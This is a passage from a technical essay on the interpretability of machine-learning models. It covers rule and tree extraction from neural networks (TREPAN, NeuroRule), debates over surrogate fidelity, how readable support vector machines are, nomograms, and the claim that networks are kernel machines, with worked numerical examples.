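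The promoter tree, by contrast, was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). By the same arithmetic, the network made about 44 mistakes on the 468 sequences. The tree repeated only about 18 of them and made about 40 new ones. It therefore recognises promoters fairly well but is a poor guide to this network's errors. On the other two tasks, the trees repeated about 83% of the network's mistakes for voting and 58% for protein coding.

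It is also uncertain whether querying the network made the promoter tree more faithful. Two classifiers whose accuracies differ by 13.5 points must disagree on at least 13.5% of cases, so C4.5's heart tree could have matched the network on at most 86.5% of patients, well below TREPAN's 94.1%. For promoters, the accuracy gap between C4.5 and the network is only 6.2 points. The experiment did not measure the fidelity of C4.5's promoter tree, which could have been anywhere up to 93.8%.

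### Reading the heart-disease tree

Craven prints a typical heart tree from the later runs. Its first test asks whether at least 4 of these 10 conditions hold:

- the chest pain is typical angina;
- the chest pain is non-anginal;
- a segment of the exercise heart trace slopes down;
- the same segment slopes up;
- exercise does not bring on angina;
- the patient is female;
- fasting blood sugar is high;
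- the resting heart trace is normal;
- no major vessels show up under fluoroscopy, a type of X-ray;
- a further exercise test is normal.

The tree classifies patients who pass as healthy. Of those who fail, it classifies anyone with an abnormal result on the last exercise test, or with at least one vessel showing, as having heart disease. It classifies the rest as healthy unless all four of these conditions hold: the resting trace suggests an enlarged heart, the exercise trace does not slope up, exercise brings on angina, and the patient otherwise has no chest pain.

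Seven tests therefore cover every possible patient. Much of the tree is unsurprising, but a doctor would probably question two of the ten conditions. High blood sugar and typical angina both count in the patient's favour, although both are usually warning signs. This may be a quirk of the sample of 303 patients, many of whom were presumably in hospital because of their symptoms. It could also be an artefact of how TREPAN built the test. The tree alone isn't enough to tell which, but a simple check is to change only the blood sugar in some patients' records and see whether the network's diagnosis changes.

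The first test in the promoter tree from the same runs lists ten letters, four between positions −36 and −31 and six between −14 and −8. These two regions are the contact sites from the biology textbooks, and this time nobody had built them into the network. But three later tests list 17, 18 and 15 letters scattered along the whole sequence, and these tests are hard to interpret.

### Which parts of TREPAN matter

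Craven also removed parts of TREPAN one at a time and measured fidelity on six tasks. M-of-N tests helped on most of them. On the promoters task, a tree with a single M-of-N test was more faithful than much larger trees with one condition per test.

Generated inputs clearly helped on three tasks (heart disease, promoters and word stress) and made little difference on two. On the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, TREPAN did considerably better without them, because the features depended on one another in ways that the generated inputs did not reflect. Growing the tree best-first rather than a whole level at a time made no real difference to fidelity, but it gives finer control over the tree's size, since the user can stop after any number of tests.

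Two further experiments used networks that other researchers had built without planning to extract rules. The first network predicted whether the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark would rise or fall the next day. TREPAN's tree had 5 tests with a total of 14 conditions and was right on 60.6% of 216 test days, against 61.6% for the network. C4.5's tree had 103 tests and was right on 52.8%, the same as predicting that the rate would keep moving in the previous day's direction. With so few test days, none of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level.

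The exchange-rate tree agreed with the network only about 80% of the time, and adding more tests didn't help. But trading on the tree's predictions would have produced profits and losses very close to the network's. Craven attributes this to the network often predicting a change near zero, where a tiny shift turns "up" into "down". The tree missed many of these small reversals but followed the large movements.

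The second network controlled a lift in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether to stop at the next floor or continue. A tree with 4 tests agreed with it in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Here Craven could check the disagreements directly, because the network gives each action a score. Most occurred where the two scores were almost equal, and when one score was much higher, the tree nearly always chose that action. The overall percentage is harder to judge because four of the tree's five leaves give "continue", so a rule that never stopped the lift might also have agreed with the network quite often.

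These cases suggest that a single fidelity figure can understate as well as overstate how well a tree describes the network. A tree that differs from the network only where the network's outputs are nearly tied is a better description than one with the same fidelity that differs on clear cases. Craven proposed adding a third label, "either", for situations where the network's output does not strongly favor one answer.

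### Evolving rules that imitate a network

The same basic approach is still in use. In *NeuroRule* (September 2026), Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen also use a network's answers as training labels, but they evolve a set of rules instead of growing a tree as TREPAN does. They start with 100 rule sets and score each by how often it gives the network's answer. The better ones become parents, and each new rule set combines rules from two parents, with random changes such as a different cutoff or an extra condition. This repeats for 200 generations. When several rules apply to a case, each adds its weight to the label it supports, and the label with the highest total is chosen. A default label covers cases that no rule matches.

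When scored only on agreement, the rule sets became long, with averages between 39 and 197 conditions. Kodavanti and colleagues therefore added a second goal, using as few conditions as possible, and a selection method that keeps the rule sets with the best compromises between agreement and length.

They tested this on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data, with networks that had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The networks and rules learned only from patients whose measurements were all in the middle of the range, so that patients with extreme values could serve as a harder test. As a baseline, the researchers evolved rules in the same way from the true labels, without a network. These are the accuracies when the middle 80% of the data was available for training, with the goal of brevity switched on:

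| Task and patients | Network | Rules evolved from the data | Rules evolved from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle | 100% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, extreme | 75.9% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| Heart disease, middle | 88.8% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Heart disease, extreme | 77.7% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| Diabetes, middle | 74.9% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| Diabetes, extreme | 69.2% | 70.9% | 69.8% |

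The rules from the network were short, averaging 1.5 conditions for breast cancer, 7 for heart disease and 5.8 for diabetes. Favoring short rules lowered accuracy only slightly and sometimes raised it, presumably because short rules can't include exceptions for individual patients.

Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that the network smooths out noise in the data and so gives the rules a better target. Their results support this for the long rule sets, where imitating the network beat learning from the data in 15 of 18 comparisons. For the short, readable rule sets, it did so in only 8 of 18. (Three of the baseline figures for diabetes are identical with and without the goal of brevity, which may be a copying error.) The network-based rules were longer than the baseline in three of the nine short-rule comparisons, once with 13.9 conditions against 7.5, although the paper describes them as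 consistently shorter. For someone who wants short, accurate rules for these tasks, it is not clear that training a network first is worth the trouble.

The paper doesn't report fidelity separately, but the accuracies limit what it could be. The network made no mistakes on the middle group of breast cancer patients, so the rules' fidelity there equals their accuracy, 94.7%. On the extreme patients, the accuracies of the rules and the network differ by 16.6 points, so the two can have agreed on at most 83.4% of cases. Kodavanti and colleagues present the rules' better performance on extreme cases as a strength. It is a strength for a doctor who wants correct diagnoses, but for someone auditing the network, it means the rules fail to describe the network on the cases where it is least reliable.

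A last experiment assumed that the original patient records were gone. The researchers invented patients by drawing each feature at random from its known range, labelled them with the network and evolved rules from them. Accuracy on real patients fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, by at most 7.5 points, and stayed the same in the other. This fits Craven's finding that when TREPAN drew inputs evenly from the whole range, its trees were clearly less faithful to the network on three of six tasks. In both cases, the program was partly fitting the network's behaviour on inputs that don't occur in real data.

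### Whether a surrogate is worth having

Rudin (2019) makes the best-known objection to this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. If a surrogate always gave the model's answer, it could replace the model. If it sometimes gives a different answer, it describes the model wrongly in those cases, and a user can't easily tell which cases they are. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about one in ten of the model's decisions. Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start, and argues that on data with meaningful features this often loses little or no accuracy.

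A user who still has the model can tell when the surrogate fails. A hospital using the network and tree from the heart experiment could run both on every patient. For the 94% on whom they agree, the tree gives a reason that leads to the same diagnosis, though the network may have reached it differently. The hospital could send the other 6% of cases to a doctor without an explanation. A patient or court that has only the tree can't make this comparison.

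A perfect surrogate makes the original model unnecessary for someone choosing which model to use. But if a bank has already used a network to turn down thousands of applicants, an auditor can use a faithful tree to understand those decisions, which replacing the network would not explain.

Whether readable models lose accuracy depends on the task and on how they are trained. On heart disease, C4.5's tree was almost 11 points less accurate than a tree of similar size that TREPAN extracted from a network. This result counts against simply training a tree on the data, but it is compatible with Rudin's main advice, since the hospital could use TREPAN's tree and discard the network. For the short rules in *NeuroRule*, however, learning directly from the data worked just as well as going through a network.

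Zhou distinguishes between building a good readable classifier and understanding a particular network, which explains much of this disagreement. Rules with 100% fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, so making rules match the network more closely can produce a less accurate classifier.

Zhou also comes close to Rudin's position in accepting that a network is worth using to obtain readable rules only if it suits the problem better than other methods do. Rudin's objection is then strongest against people who want a readable classifier and haven't checked whether they could train one directly. It is weaker against people who must examine a network that somebody else chose, although an unfaithful surrogate does them the most harm.

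### Tree size and understanding

All of this assumes that people understand the extracted tree. Craven acknowledged that comprehensibility is hard to measure and used size as a stand-in, citing psychological studies from the 1960s to the 1980s in which people preferred simple concepts. But there are at least two ways to measure the size of a tree with M-of-N tests, and they can give opposite results. In the four-task experiment, TREPAN's promoter trees averaged fewer tests than C4.5's (9.2 against 11.2) but more conditions within those tests (23.8 against 11.2).

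One of Craven's trees for protein-coding DNA is an extreme example. It has only two tests, but the first requires at least 11 of 13 conditions to hold, and the second at least 14 of 28. Each condition is the presence or absence of a three-letter DNA word. The tree classifies a sequence as protein-coding if it passes the first test and fails the second. A biologist would recognise part of the first list, which includes the absence of TAA, TAG and TGA, the three words that end a gene. The second list is much harder to summarise, and a reader can apply that test by counting without understanding what the network has learned.

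Experiments with users only partly support size as a measure of readability. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule...*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) asked people to answer questions using models presented as decision tables, trees or rules. Larger models generally led to slower and less accurate answers. But people were also faster, more accurate and more confident with tables than with trees or rules, so a count of tests or conditions leaves out an important part of readability. Baesens and colleagues had already chosen tables for their credit rules.

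Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found that the kind of complexity also matters. Introducing newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeating variables did, a difference that a count of conditions does not capture.

People can also understand a rule without believing it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgements of how plausible people found various rules. They found no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some subjects. The rules that *NeuroRule* produced for breast cancer, which averaged 1.5 conditions, may be easy to follow but still seem too crude for a doctor to accept.

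None of these three studies tested M-of-N rules, so it is unclear whether people find "4 of these 10" easier or harder to follow than the equivalent list of plain rules. Researchers could test this directly by giving doctors the heart tree, asking them to predict the network's diagnosis for new patients, and comparing their predictions with the network's answers. Some errors would come from misreading the tree, and others from places where the tree disagrees with the network. Comparing the predictions with the tree's answers too would separate these two kinds of error.

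## How readable a support vector machine's decision surface is

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the surface that leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples on each side. Writers disagree about how readable this surface is. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) gives SVMs 4 out of 5 for interpretability, while the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes their structure as "much opaquer" than that of large collections of decision trees. Nusser, whom MIRI quotes, groups SVMs with neural networks as "usually hard to interpret" but counts linear models among the readable methods. Part of the disagreement arises because the term "SVM" covers both linear SVMs, which have a flat decision surface, and curved SVMs, whose surface can have almost any shape.

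### The widest gap

Suppose a bank has records of four borrowers, with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars:

| Borrower | Income | Debt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | repaid |
| B | 6 | 2 | repaid |
| C | 3 | 2 | defaulted |
| D | 2 | 1 | defaulted |

Many straight lines separate the two borrowers who repaid from the two who defaulted. The SVM uses the line that is as far as possible from the nearest borrower. Here it runs midway between A and C, at right angles to the segment that joins them. B and D are further away and don't affect it. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) points out that, in general, deleting such distant examples doesn't move the boundary as long as the support vectors, here A and C, remain.

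To find the line, training looks for the smallest weights $w$ that keep every example outside the gap:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1$$

Here $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its class (1 or −1), and $b$ is a constant. The gap is $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide, so small weights mean a wide gap. Real classes often overlap, and no line then satisfies all the conditions, so the usual "soft-margin" version allows examples inside the gap or on the wrong side, with a penalty that the user sets. These examples become support vectors too.

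The trained machine classifies a new case $x$ by the sign of

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b$$

The kernel $K$ measures the similarity between the new case and a training example. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ is positive for support vectors and zero for all other examples, so only support vectors contribute to the sum.

### Linear machines

In a linear machine, the similarity of two cases is the sum of the products of their features. Training on the four borrowers gives A and C multipliers of 0.4 each and a constant of −2.6, so

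$$f = 0.4(5 \times \text{income} + 1 \times \text{debt}) - 0.4(3 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{debt}) - 2.6$$

$$f = 0.8 \times \text{income} - 0.4 \times \text{debt} - 2.6$$

The bank lends to anyone who earns more than $32,500 plus half of what they owe. The support vectors no longer appear in the formula, and they wouldn't even if there were a thousand of them. A linear machine always reduces to one weight per feature and a constant, like the single-unit network that made the bank's loan decisions earlier.

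Comparing weights makes sense only after putting the features on a common scale. If the bank recorded debt in dollars, the same line would have a debt weight of −0.00004. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* scaled its two inputs this way before training a linear SVM to sort colours into two categories. The SVM was 95.9% accurate in cross-validation. Its squared weights were 1 and 0.0045, a ratio of about 221, which shows that it relied mostly on one input. The weights themselves have a ratio of only about 15, so squaring makes the second input look less important than it is.

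A large weight also doesn't identify what settled a particular case. Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give an example with two features that range from 0 to 1:

$$f = -0.8 f_1 + 2 f_2 + 0.05$$

The second feature has the larger weight, but the first determines the class of a case with $f_1 = 0.0526$ and $f_2 = 0.3$. Even if $f_2$ drops to 0, the score is 0.05 − 0.042, which is still positive. If $f_1$ rises to 1 instead, the score falls to −0.15 and the class changes. The larger weight is still the better guide over the whole range, since $f_2$ guarantees a positive score whenever it exceeds 0.375, and $f_1$ does so only below 0.0625.

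Correlated features cause more trouble. Suppose the bank enters income twice, once as salary and once as yearly deposits that match it. Retraining on the same four borrowers gives weights of 0.44 on salary, 0.44 on deposits and −0.22 on debt, so someone who looks only at salary sees half the effect of income. The line also moves, to $36,250 plus a quarter of the debt, although the deposits add no new information about any borrower. This happens because training penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller when a weight is split between two copies than when it is all on one.

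A weight describes how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. If salary and deposits always move together, no two real applicants differ in only one of them.

### Two curved machines

Take the exclusive-or problem again, this time with inputs of 1 and −1, so that the positive cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the classes, so the machine needs a curved kernel such as

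$$K(x, z) = (1 + x \cdot z)^2$$

where $x \cdot z = x_1z_1 + x_2z_2$. Training makes all four cases support vectors, with multipliers of 1/8 and a constant of 0. To classify the case (1, 1), the machine adds up four contributions:

| Support vector | Class | Similarity to (1, 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | negative | 9 | −9/8 |
| (−1, −1) | negative | 1 | −1/8 |
| (1, −1) | positive | 1 | 1/8 |
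| (−1, 1) | positive | 1 | 1/8 |

The total is −1, so the answer is negative. The table is correct but gives little idea of what the machine does in general. For that, expand the kernel:

$$(1 + x \cdot z)^2 = 1 + x_1^2z_1^2 + x_2^2z_2^2 + 2x_1z_1 + 2x_2z_2 + 2x_1x_2z_1z_2$$

When the four support vectors take the place of $z$, the first five terms cancel, because each has the same total over the positive cases as over the negative ones. In the last term, $z_1z_2$ is 1 for both negative cases and −1 for both positive ones. All four contributions therefore have the same sign, and the sum is

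$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{8} \times (-4) \times 2x_1x_2 = -x_1x_2$$

The score is positive exactly when the inputs have opposite signs. In this form, the machine is as easy to read as a rule, although its condition depends on a product of features rather than a single feature.

Every SVM with a polynomial kernel can be expanded in this way, but the number of terms grows quickly. The squared kernel produces 6 terms for two features, 231 for 20 and 5,151 for 100. *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) studies a more flexible kernel that can raise each feature to a chosen power before multiplying the features together. With six features and powers up to 5, this kernel produces 46,656 terms.

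Squaring the coefficients and adding them up in groups gives a manageable profile of the machine. Of the 46,656 terms, 30 involve a single feature, 375 involve a pair, and nearly all the others involve three or more. For a machine with the score $-x_1x_2$, the profile would assign the entire total to the pair and nothing to either input alone. On four constructed problems, Soto-Larrosa and colleagues found machines with matched predictive performance but substantially different profiles, so one cannot tell from accuracy whether a machine depends on single features or on combinations. Squaring discards the signs, so the profile can show that income matters but not whether a higher income helps.

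The most common curved kernel, the Gaussian, doesn't expand into a finite list of products. It gives two identical cases a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. Take a machine with one feature, similarities of $e^{-(x-c)^2}$, and support vectors at 0, 2 and 4 with weights of 1, −2 and 1. With a constant of 0, its score is

$$f(x) = e^{-x^2} - 2e^{-(x-2)^2} + e^{-(x-4)^2}$$

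| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.96 | −0.37 | −1.96 | −0.37 | 0.96 |

The score is negative only when the feature x is between about 0.83 and 3.17. Raising x from 0 to 2 changes the answer from positive to negative, and raising it to 4 changes it back, so no single weight could describe the effect. Yet anyone can plot the score and find a short, nearly exact rule, "negative if x is between 0.83 and 3.17."

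The plot also shows where the score is close to zero, which the rule leaves out. At x = 10, far from every support vector, the score is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the machine classifies the case as positive on almost no evidence.

Plotting stops working when there are many features, and a Gaussian SVM doesn't split into one plot per feature. Its similarity score for two cases is the product of their similarities on each feature, so one large difference brings the score close to 0 however well the other features match. A sum of separate scores for each feature can't do this. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) similarly proves that, with more than one feature, the Gaussian kernel has no "interpretable" set of derived features, roughly meaning ones that each depend on a single original feature. This is true even if the derived features are fitted to the data. The paper is about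 grouping unlabelled cases, but the theorem concerns the kernel itself, so it also applies to SVMs.

### Are they easier to read than networks?

Four properties of SVMs help a reader less than they seem to. The decision function is a finite sum, its terms refer to real training cases, training has one best solution, and a linear machine has one weight per feature.

A neural network is also a finite formula, so the length of an SVM's sum matters more than the fact that it is finite. In a soft-margin SVM, every training example on the wrong side of the surface becomes a support vector. If the classes overlap enough to put 10% of borrowers on the wrong side, an SVM trained on 1,000 bank records has at least 100 support vectors, and one trained on 100,000 has at least 10,000. A neural network of fixed size doesn't grow with the training data. In an interview, Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors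 of the SVM, describes a problem with few features on which accuracy was 85–87% with 15,000 training examples and 98% with 500,000, and concludes that a good decision rule is not a simple one. An SVM that misclassified 2% of those 500,000 examples would have at least 10,000 support vectors.

The link to real cases is the most distinctive of the four advantages. A user can ask which support vectors contributed most to a decision, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, describes a method that reports them. In the Gaussian example, a case at x = 1 gets 0.37 from the support vector at 0, −0.74 from the one at 2, and almost nothing from the one at 4. The explanation "negative because it resembles the case at 2" is reasonable but incomplete, because x = 1 is equally similar to the case at 0. The result is negative because the case at 2 has twice the weight, and that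 weight depends on the whole training set.

Support vectors also make odd examples to show people. Borrowers B and D are the clearest cases in the bank's records, but both have a multiplier of zero, so neither is a support vector. A declined applicant would instead be told that they resemble C, the defaulter who came closest to qualifying. With a soft-margin machine, the applicant could even be compared to someone the machine misclassifies.

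With some kernels, "similarity" doesn't match the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the squared kernel, (1, 1) is equally similar to (−1, −1), which differs from it on both inputs, and (1, −1), which differs on only one. The similarity of (1, 1) to (3, 3) is 49, but its similarity to itself is only 9.

Sometimes the choice of support vectors is arbitrary. Suppose a linear machine learns from four cases at the corners of a square, with positive cases at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and negative cases at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The best boundary is the vertical line through the origin. Multipliers of 1/4 on all four cases produce this line, as do multipliers of 1/2 on the top two and 0 on the bottom two, or the reverse. The surface is the same each time, but an explanation based on individual cases would depend on which multipliers the software returned.

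*Support vector machines/relevance vector machine for remote sensing classification* (2011) notes that even a reliable list of support vectors only reduces the amount of data to look at. Citing Jakulin and colleagues, the review says the list still doesn't show which factors matter most, how large their effects are, or how they interact.

Convex training makes a support vector machine's decision surface reproducible, though not more readable. It has no local minima of the kind that trapped several of Towell and Shavlik's networks, so the same data, kernel and settings lead to the same surface. By contrast, according to *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, even two identical copies of a network will be influenced by different data points if they see the same examples in a different order. A reproducible surface is easier to audit, because rules extracted from it remain accurate when somebody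 repeats the training. But the person training the machine still chooses the kernel and the penalty for errors, and different choices can produce different surfaces with similar accuracy.

The weights of a linear SVM are readable because the model is linear. A network without hidden units has the same kind of formula and the same difficulties with scale and correlated features. Comparing a linear SVM with a deep network therefore shows little about SVMs in general. It is fairer to compare a nonlinear SVM with a network that has hidden units, and a nonlinear SVM has no per-feature weights to read.

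A curved SVM also lacks intermediate concepts. It computes a score directly from similarities, so nothing inside it corresponds to "creditworthy" or "affordable". It therefore has no hidden units whose meanings shift or were never clear, but a person also can't break its explanation into steps, as they can with a network built from named rules. The exclusive-or machine was an exception, because expanding its kernel exposed a meaningful product. When the expansion has 46,656 products, naming them is no more practical than naming the units of a deep network.

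An SVM with a curved decision surface is easier to reproduce than a neural network and easier to trace back to its data, but not clearly easier to understand. If it has few support vectors and its kernel matches people's idea of similarity, comparing a new case with those past cases can help a reader understand the decision. A reader faced with thousands of support vectors needs a summary, such as a picture or extracted rules.

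### Nomograms

A nomogram is a chart with one scale for each variable. A person can read a value from each scale and add them up instead of calculating a formula. For a linear model, each feature gets a line marked with its possible values, and the position of each value shows how much it adds to the score. *Explaining Support Vector Machines* states that the length of a line reflects the range of that feature's contributions in the training data.

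For the four borrowers, income ranges from 2 to 6 and contributes between 1.6 and 4.8, so its line is 3.2 units long. Debt ranges from 1 to 2 and contributes between −0.4 and −0.8, so its line is only 0.4 units long. The income weight is twice the size of the debt weight, but the income line is eight times as long because incomes also vary four times as much. The line lengths are more informative than the weights alone, and changing the units wouldn't affect them as long as the boundary stays the same. To score borrower A, a loan officer reads off 4.0 for income and −0.4 for debt, adds the constant of −2.6 and gets 1.0.

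Nomograms can also represent some SVMs with curved decision surfaces. *On Integrating Information Visualization Techniques into Data Mining* (2015) reproduces a nomogram that shows the nonlinear effects of the features in an SVM with a Gaussian-type kernel, trained on the ionosphere data, a standard set of radar measurements. According to the review, nomograms can fit a complete model on a single page. For the one-feature Gaussian SVM above, the scale would place the feature values 0 and 4 at 0.96 and 2 at −1.96, making the reversal obvious.

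This requires a kernel that splits into manageable parts. *Explaining Support Vector Machines* says that the flexible kernels people mostly use can't be split into one term per feature, which rules out a simple extension of the linear chart. The strictest solution is to build the kernel as a sum of one-feature kernels before training. Each feature then has its own curve, but the machine can no longer represent exclusive-or. If a score is the sum of one part for each input, then

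$$f(1, 1) + f(-1, -1) = f(1, -1) + f(-1, 1)$$

because both sides contain the same four parts. Exclusive-or requires the left side to be negative and the right side to be positive. Kernels that also include pairs of features can solve the problem, but they need a more complicated chart.

Nomograms do not favour SVMs over networks either. *The Partial Response Network* (2019) presents one for a neural network. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) lists nomograms among aids designed for particular algorithms, and proposes plots that work with any model. Each plot is a curve showing how the model's prediction for a case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Much of a nomogram's readability comes from limiting how features can interact, and a designer can impose that limit on either kind of model.

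### Are networks really kernel machines?

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which makes small changes to the weights to reduce error. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that the resulting networks are approximately kernel machines, and that this "greatly enhances the interpretability of deep network weights". If so, the contrast between networks and SVMs would largely disappear.

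The argument follows the network's output for a new case $x$ during training. Each training example $x_i$ changes the weights a little. That change affects the output for $x$ to the extent that the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. The gradient $\nabla_w f(x)$ lists how much the output for $x$ would respond to a small change in each weight, so multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a measure of similarity:

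$$K_t(x, x_i) = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_i)$$

The subscript $t$ is needed because the gradients change as training proceeds. Adding up all the small changes gives the final output for N training examples:

$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{start}}(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \int L'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt$$

where $L'_i(t)$ measures how strongly the error on example i pushes its output at time t. Domingos adds up $K_t$ over the whole of training to get a "path kernel", and rewrites the formula as a sum of path-kernel similarities with a coefficient for each training example.

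For example, the model $f = v \times u \times x$ has two weights, $u$ and $v$. Its output changes with $u$ at the rate $vx$ and with $v$ at the rate $ux$, so the similarity of two inputs $x$ and $z$ is $(u^2 + v^2)xz$. If both weights grow from 1 to 2 during training, the similarity rises from $2xz$ to $8xz$. A person chooses an SVM's similarity function before training, whereas this one depends on the weights it is meant to explain.

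Several researchers object to the coefficients. To get $L'_i$ out of the integral, Domingos replaces it with an average over training, weighted by $K_t(x, x_i)$. Since these weights depend on $x$, every new case has its own set of coefficients. The constant also depends on $x$, because it is the untrained network's output for that case. Domingos acknowledges both differences from an ordinary kernel machine. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) identifies the same step, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call the resulting coefficients "difficult to interpret". They prefer to leave the formula as an integral, which still compares the new case with every training example but is not a standard kernel machine.

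Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, correct the claim for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every case. They meet this condition by starting the last layer's weights at zero. Their kernel machine has fixed coefficients and accounts for the finite steps of real training, whereas Domingos's result assumes infinitely small ones. For a small network with one hidden layer, the kernel machine reproduced the outputs to within the computer's rounding error. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, a close match required 200 intermediate points within each training step.

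Other versions of the result have their own conditions. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) proves an equivalence for infinitely wide networks, whose kernel stays fixed during training, and bounds how far a finite network can differ. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend Domingos's formula to training on random batches of examples, including with Adam. Their theorem describes the network's output averaged over the randomness of training, with an error that shrinks with the step size. The particular network an auditor has may differ from that average. The theorem's assumptions also exclude ReLU units.

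Infinitely wide networks are the closest to ordinary kernel machines, but also the least like practical networks. Guo and colleagues note that trained networks substantially outperform the fixed kernels of their untrained versions, which suggests that changes in the kernel account for much of what networks learn. The Alignment Forum post *NTK GP models of neural nets can't learn features* argues that these fixed-kernel models can't learn new features at all, although a commenter asks for an experiment rather than a proof.

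The most readable results come from very small problems. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a smaller disc inside it. The training examples that its kernel ranked as most similar to a new point were roughly the ones plotted nearest to it, so a person could make sense of the comparison. They then trained networks to fill in the outline of a shape. One reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in its training set but failed on very different ones, and Courtois and colleagues report that the kernel view had limits as an explanation.

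They attribute the failure to networks only being able to interpolate between training examples, as Domingos's theorem suggests. But in their own results, a network with a suitable structure and enough width learned the correct algorithm for a one-dimensional version of the task. After training on inputs with 10 marked positions, it made almost no errors on inputs with 20. The kernel formula applies to both successes and failures, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict which will occur.

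Bell and colleagues examined their exact kernel on three clusters of points and found the results odd. The training points that contributed most to a prediction were not the closest ones, and some points near the decision surface had slightly more influence than others in their class. In most directions, the kernel also gave more confident predictions further from the training data. They concluded that most contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation rather than a resemblance between particular cases.

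In a later talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos repeats that the weights are "a superposition of the training examples" and that this makes them interpretable. This view does suggest a useful question about a network, namely which training examples pushed a decision one way or the other. But the sum covers every training example, without the zero multipliers that shorten an SVM's sum. Computing the similarities also requires the network's weights from throughout training, which for 3,000 weights and 1,000 training steps means 3 million numbers instead of 3,000. Even if the equivalence were exact, a network would at best be as readable as a curved SVM with an unfamiliar kernel and as many support vectors as training examples.

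## Extracting rules from support vector machines

Most extraction methods designed for support vector machines use the support vectors to locate the decision surface, since these machines have no hidden units to turn into rules one at a time. The bank's linear machine from the previous section is small enough to try these methods on. It approves anyone who earns more than $32,500 plus half of what they owe. Its support vectors are borrower A, who repaid (income $50,000, debt $10,000), and borrower C, who defaulted (income $30,000, debt $20,000). Borrower B (income $60,000, debt $20,000) also repaid, and borrower D (income $20,000, debt $10,000) also defaulted.

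### Boxes around cluster centres

Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, introduced a method called SVM+Prototypes. It places a region around the centre of each class and uses a support vector to decide how far the region extends:

1. Train the machine and divide the training examples by class.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to find the centre of each class, called its prototype.
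3. Find the support vector farthest from the prototype. Build a box with the prototype at its centre and the support vector at a corner.
4. Test the box. It fails if its prototype or one of its corners belongs to another class, or if it contains a support vector from another class.
5. Turn every box that passes into a rule. If m boxes fail, group their examples into m + 1 clusters and return to step 3.
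6. After a fixed number of rounds, turn the remaining boxes into rules even if they fail the test.

For the borrowers who repaid, the prototype is an income of $55,000 and a debt of $15,000. Borrower A is the only support vector in the class, so the box covers incomes from $50,000 to $60,000 and debts from $10,000 to $20,000. The machine approves all four corners, so the box becomes a rule. The same method gives the defaulters a box covering incomes from $20,000 to $30,000 and the same range of debts.

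Neither rule covers someone with an income of $45,000 and a debt of $10,000, whom the machine would approve, or someone who earns $70,000. In a survey chapter in Diederich's book, Martens, Huysmans and colleagues (2008) list such gaps as a main drawback of SVM+Prototypes, along with rules that overlap and contradict each other. They also argue that a credit model should respect what lenders already know, for example that a higher income, all else equal, never makes an applicant a worse risk. If the bank declines everyone the "repaid" rule doesn't cover, it breaks this principle at $60,000, although the machine never does.

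The method can also build ellipsoids, which follow curved surfaces more naturally. But even with two features, an ellipsoid rule is an inequality with terms for both features, their squares and their product, so a reader would again have to interpret a formula.

Núñez and colleagues tested both versions on 12 artificial problems, each with 160 training examples and 100 test examples. Averaged over the 12, the machines misclassified 6.5% of test examples, the ellipsoid rules 7.4% and the box rules 7.8%. The rules used an average of 2.6 ellipsoids or 3.4 boxes, compared with about 15 support vectors in each machine.

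They also used the Iris data, a standard set of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements of each. They split the flowers at random 30 times, using 75% for training and 25% for testing. The average error was 3% for the machine, 4.6% for the ellipsoid rules and 4.7% for the box rules. Each test set had about 38 flowers, so on average the rules misclassified less than one more flower per split than the machine did. The paper reports errors but not fidelity, so it is unclear how many of the machine's mistakes the rules repeated.

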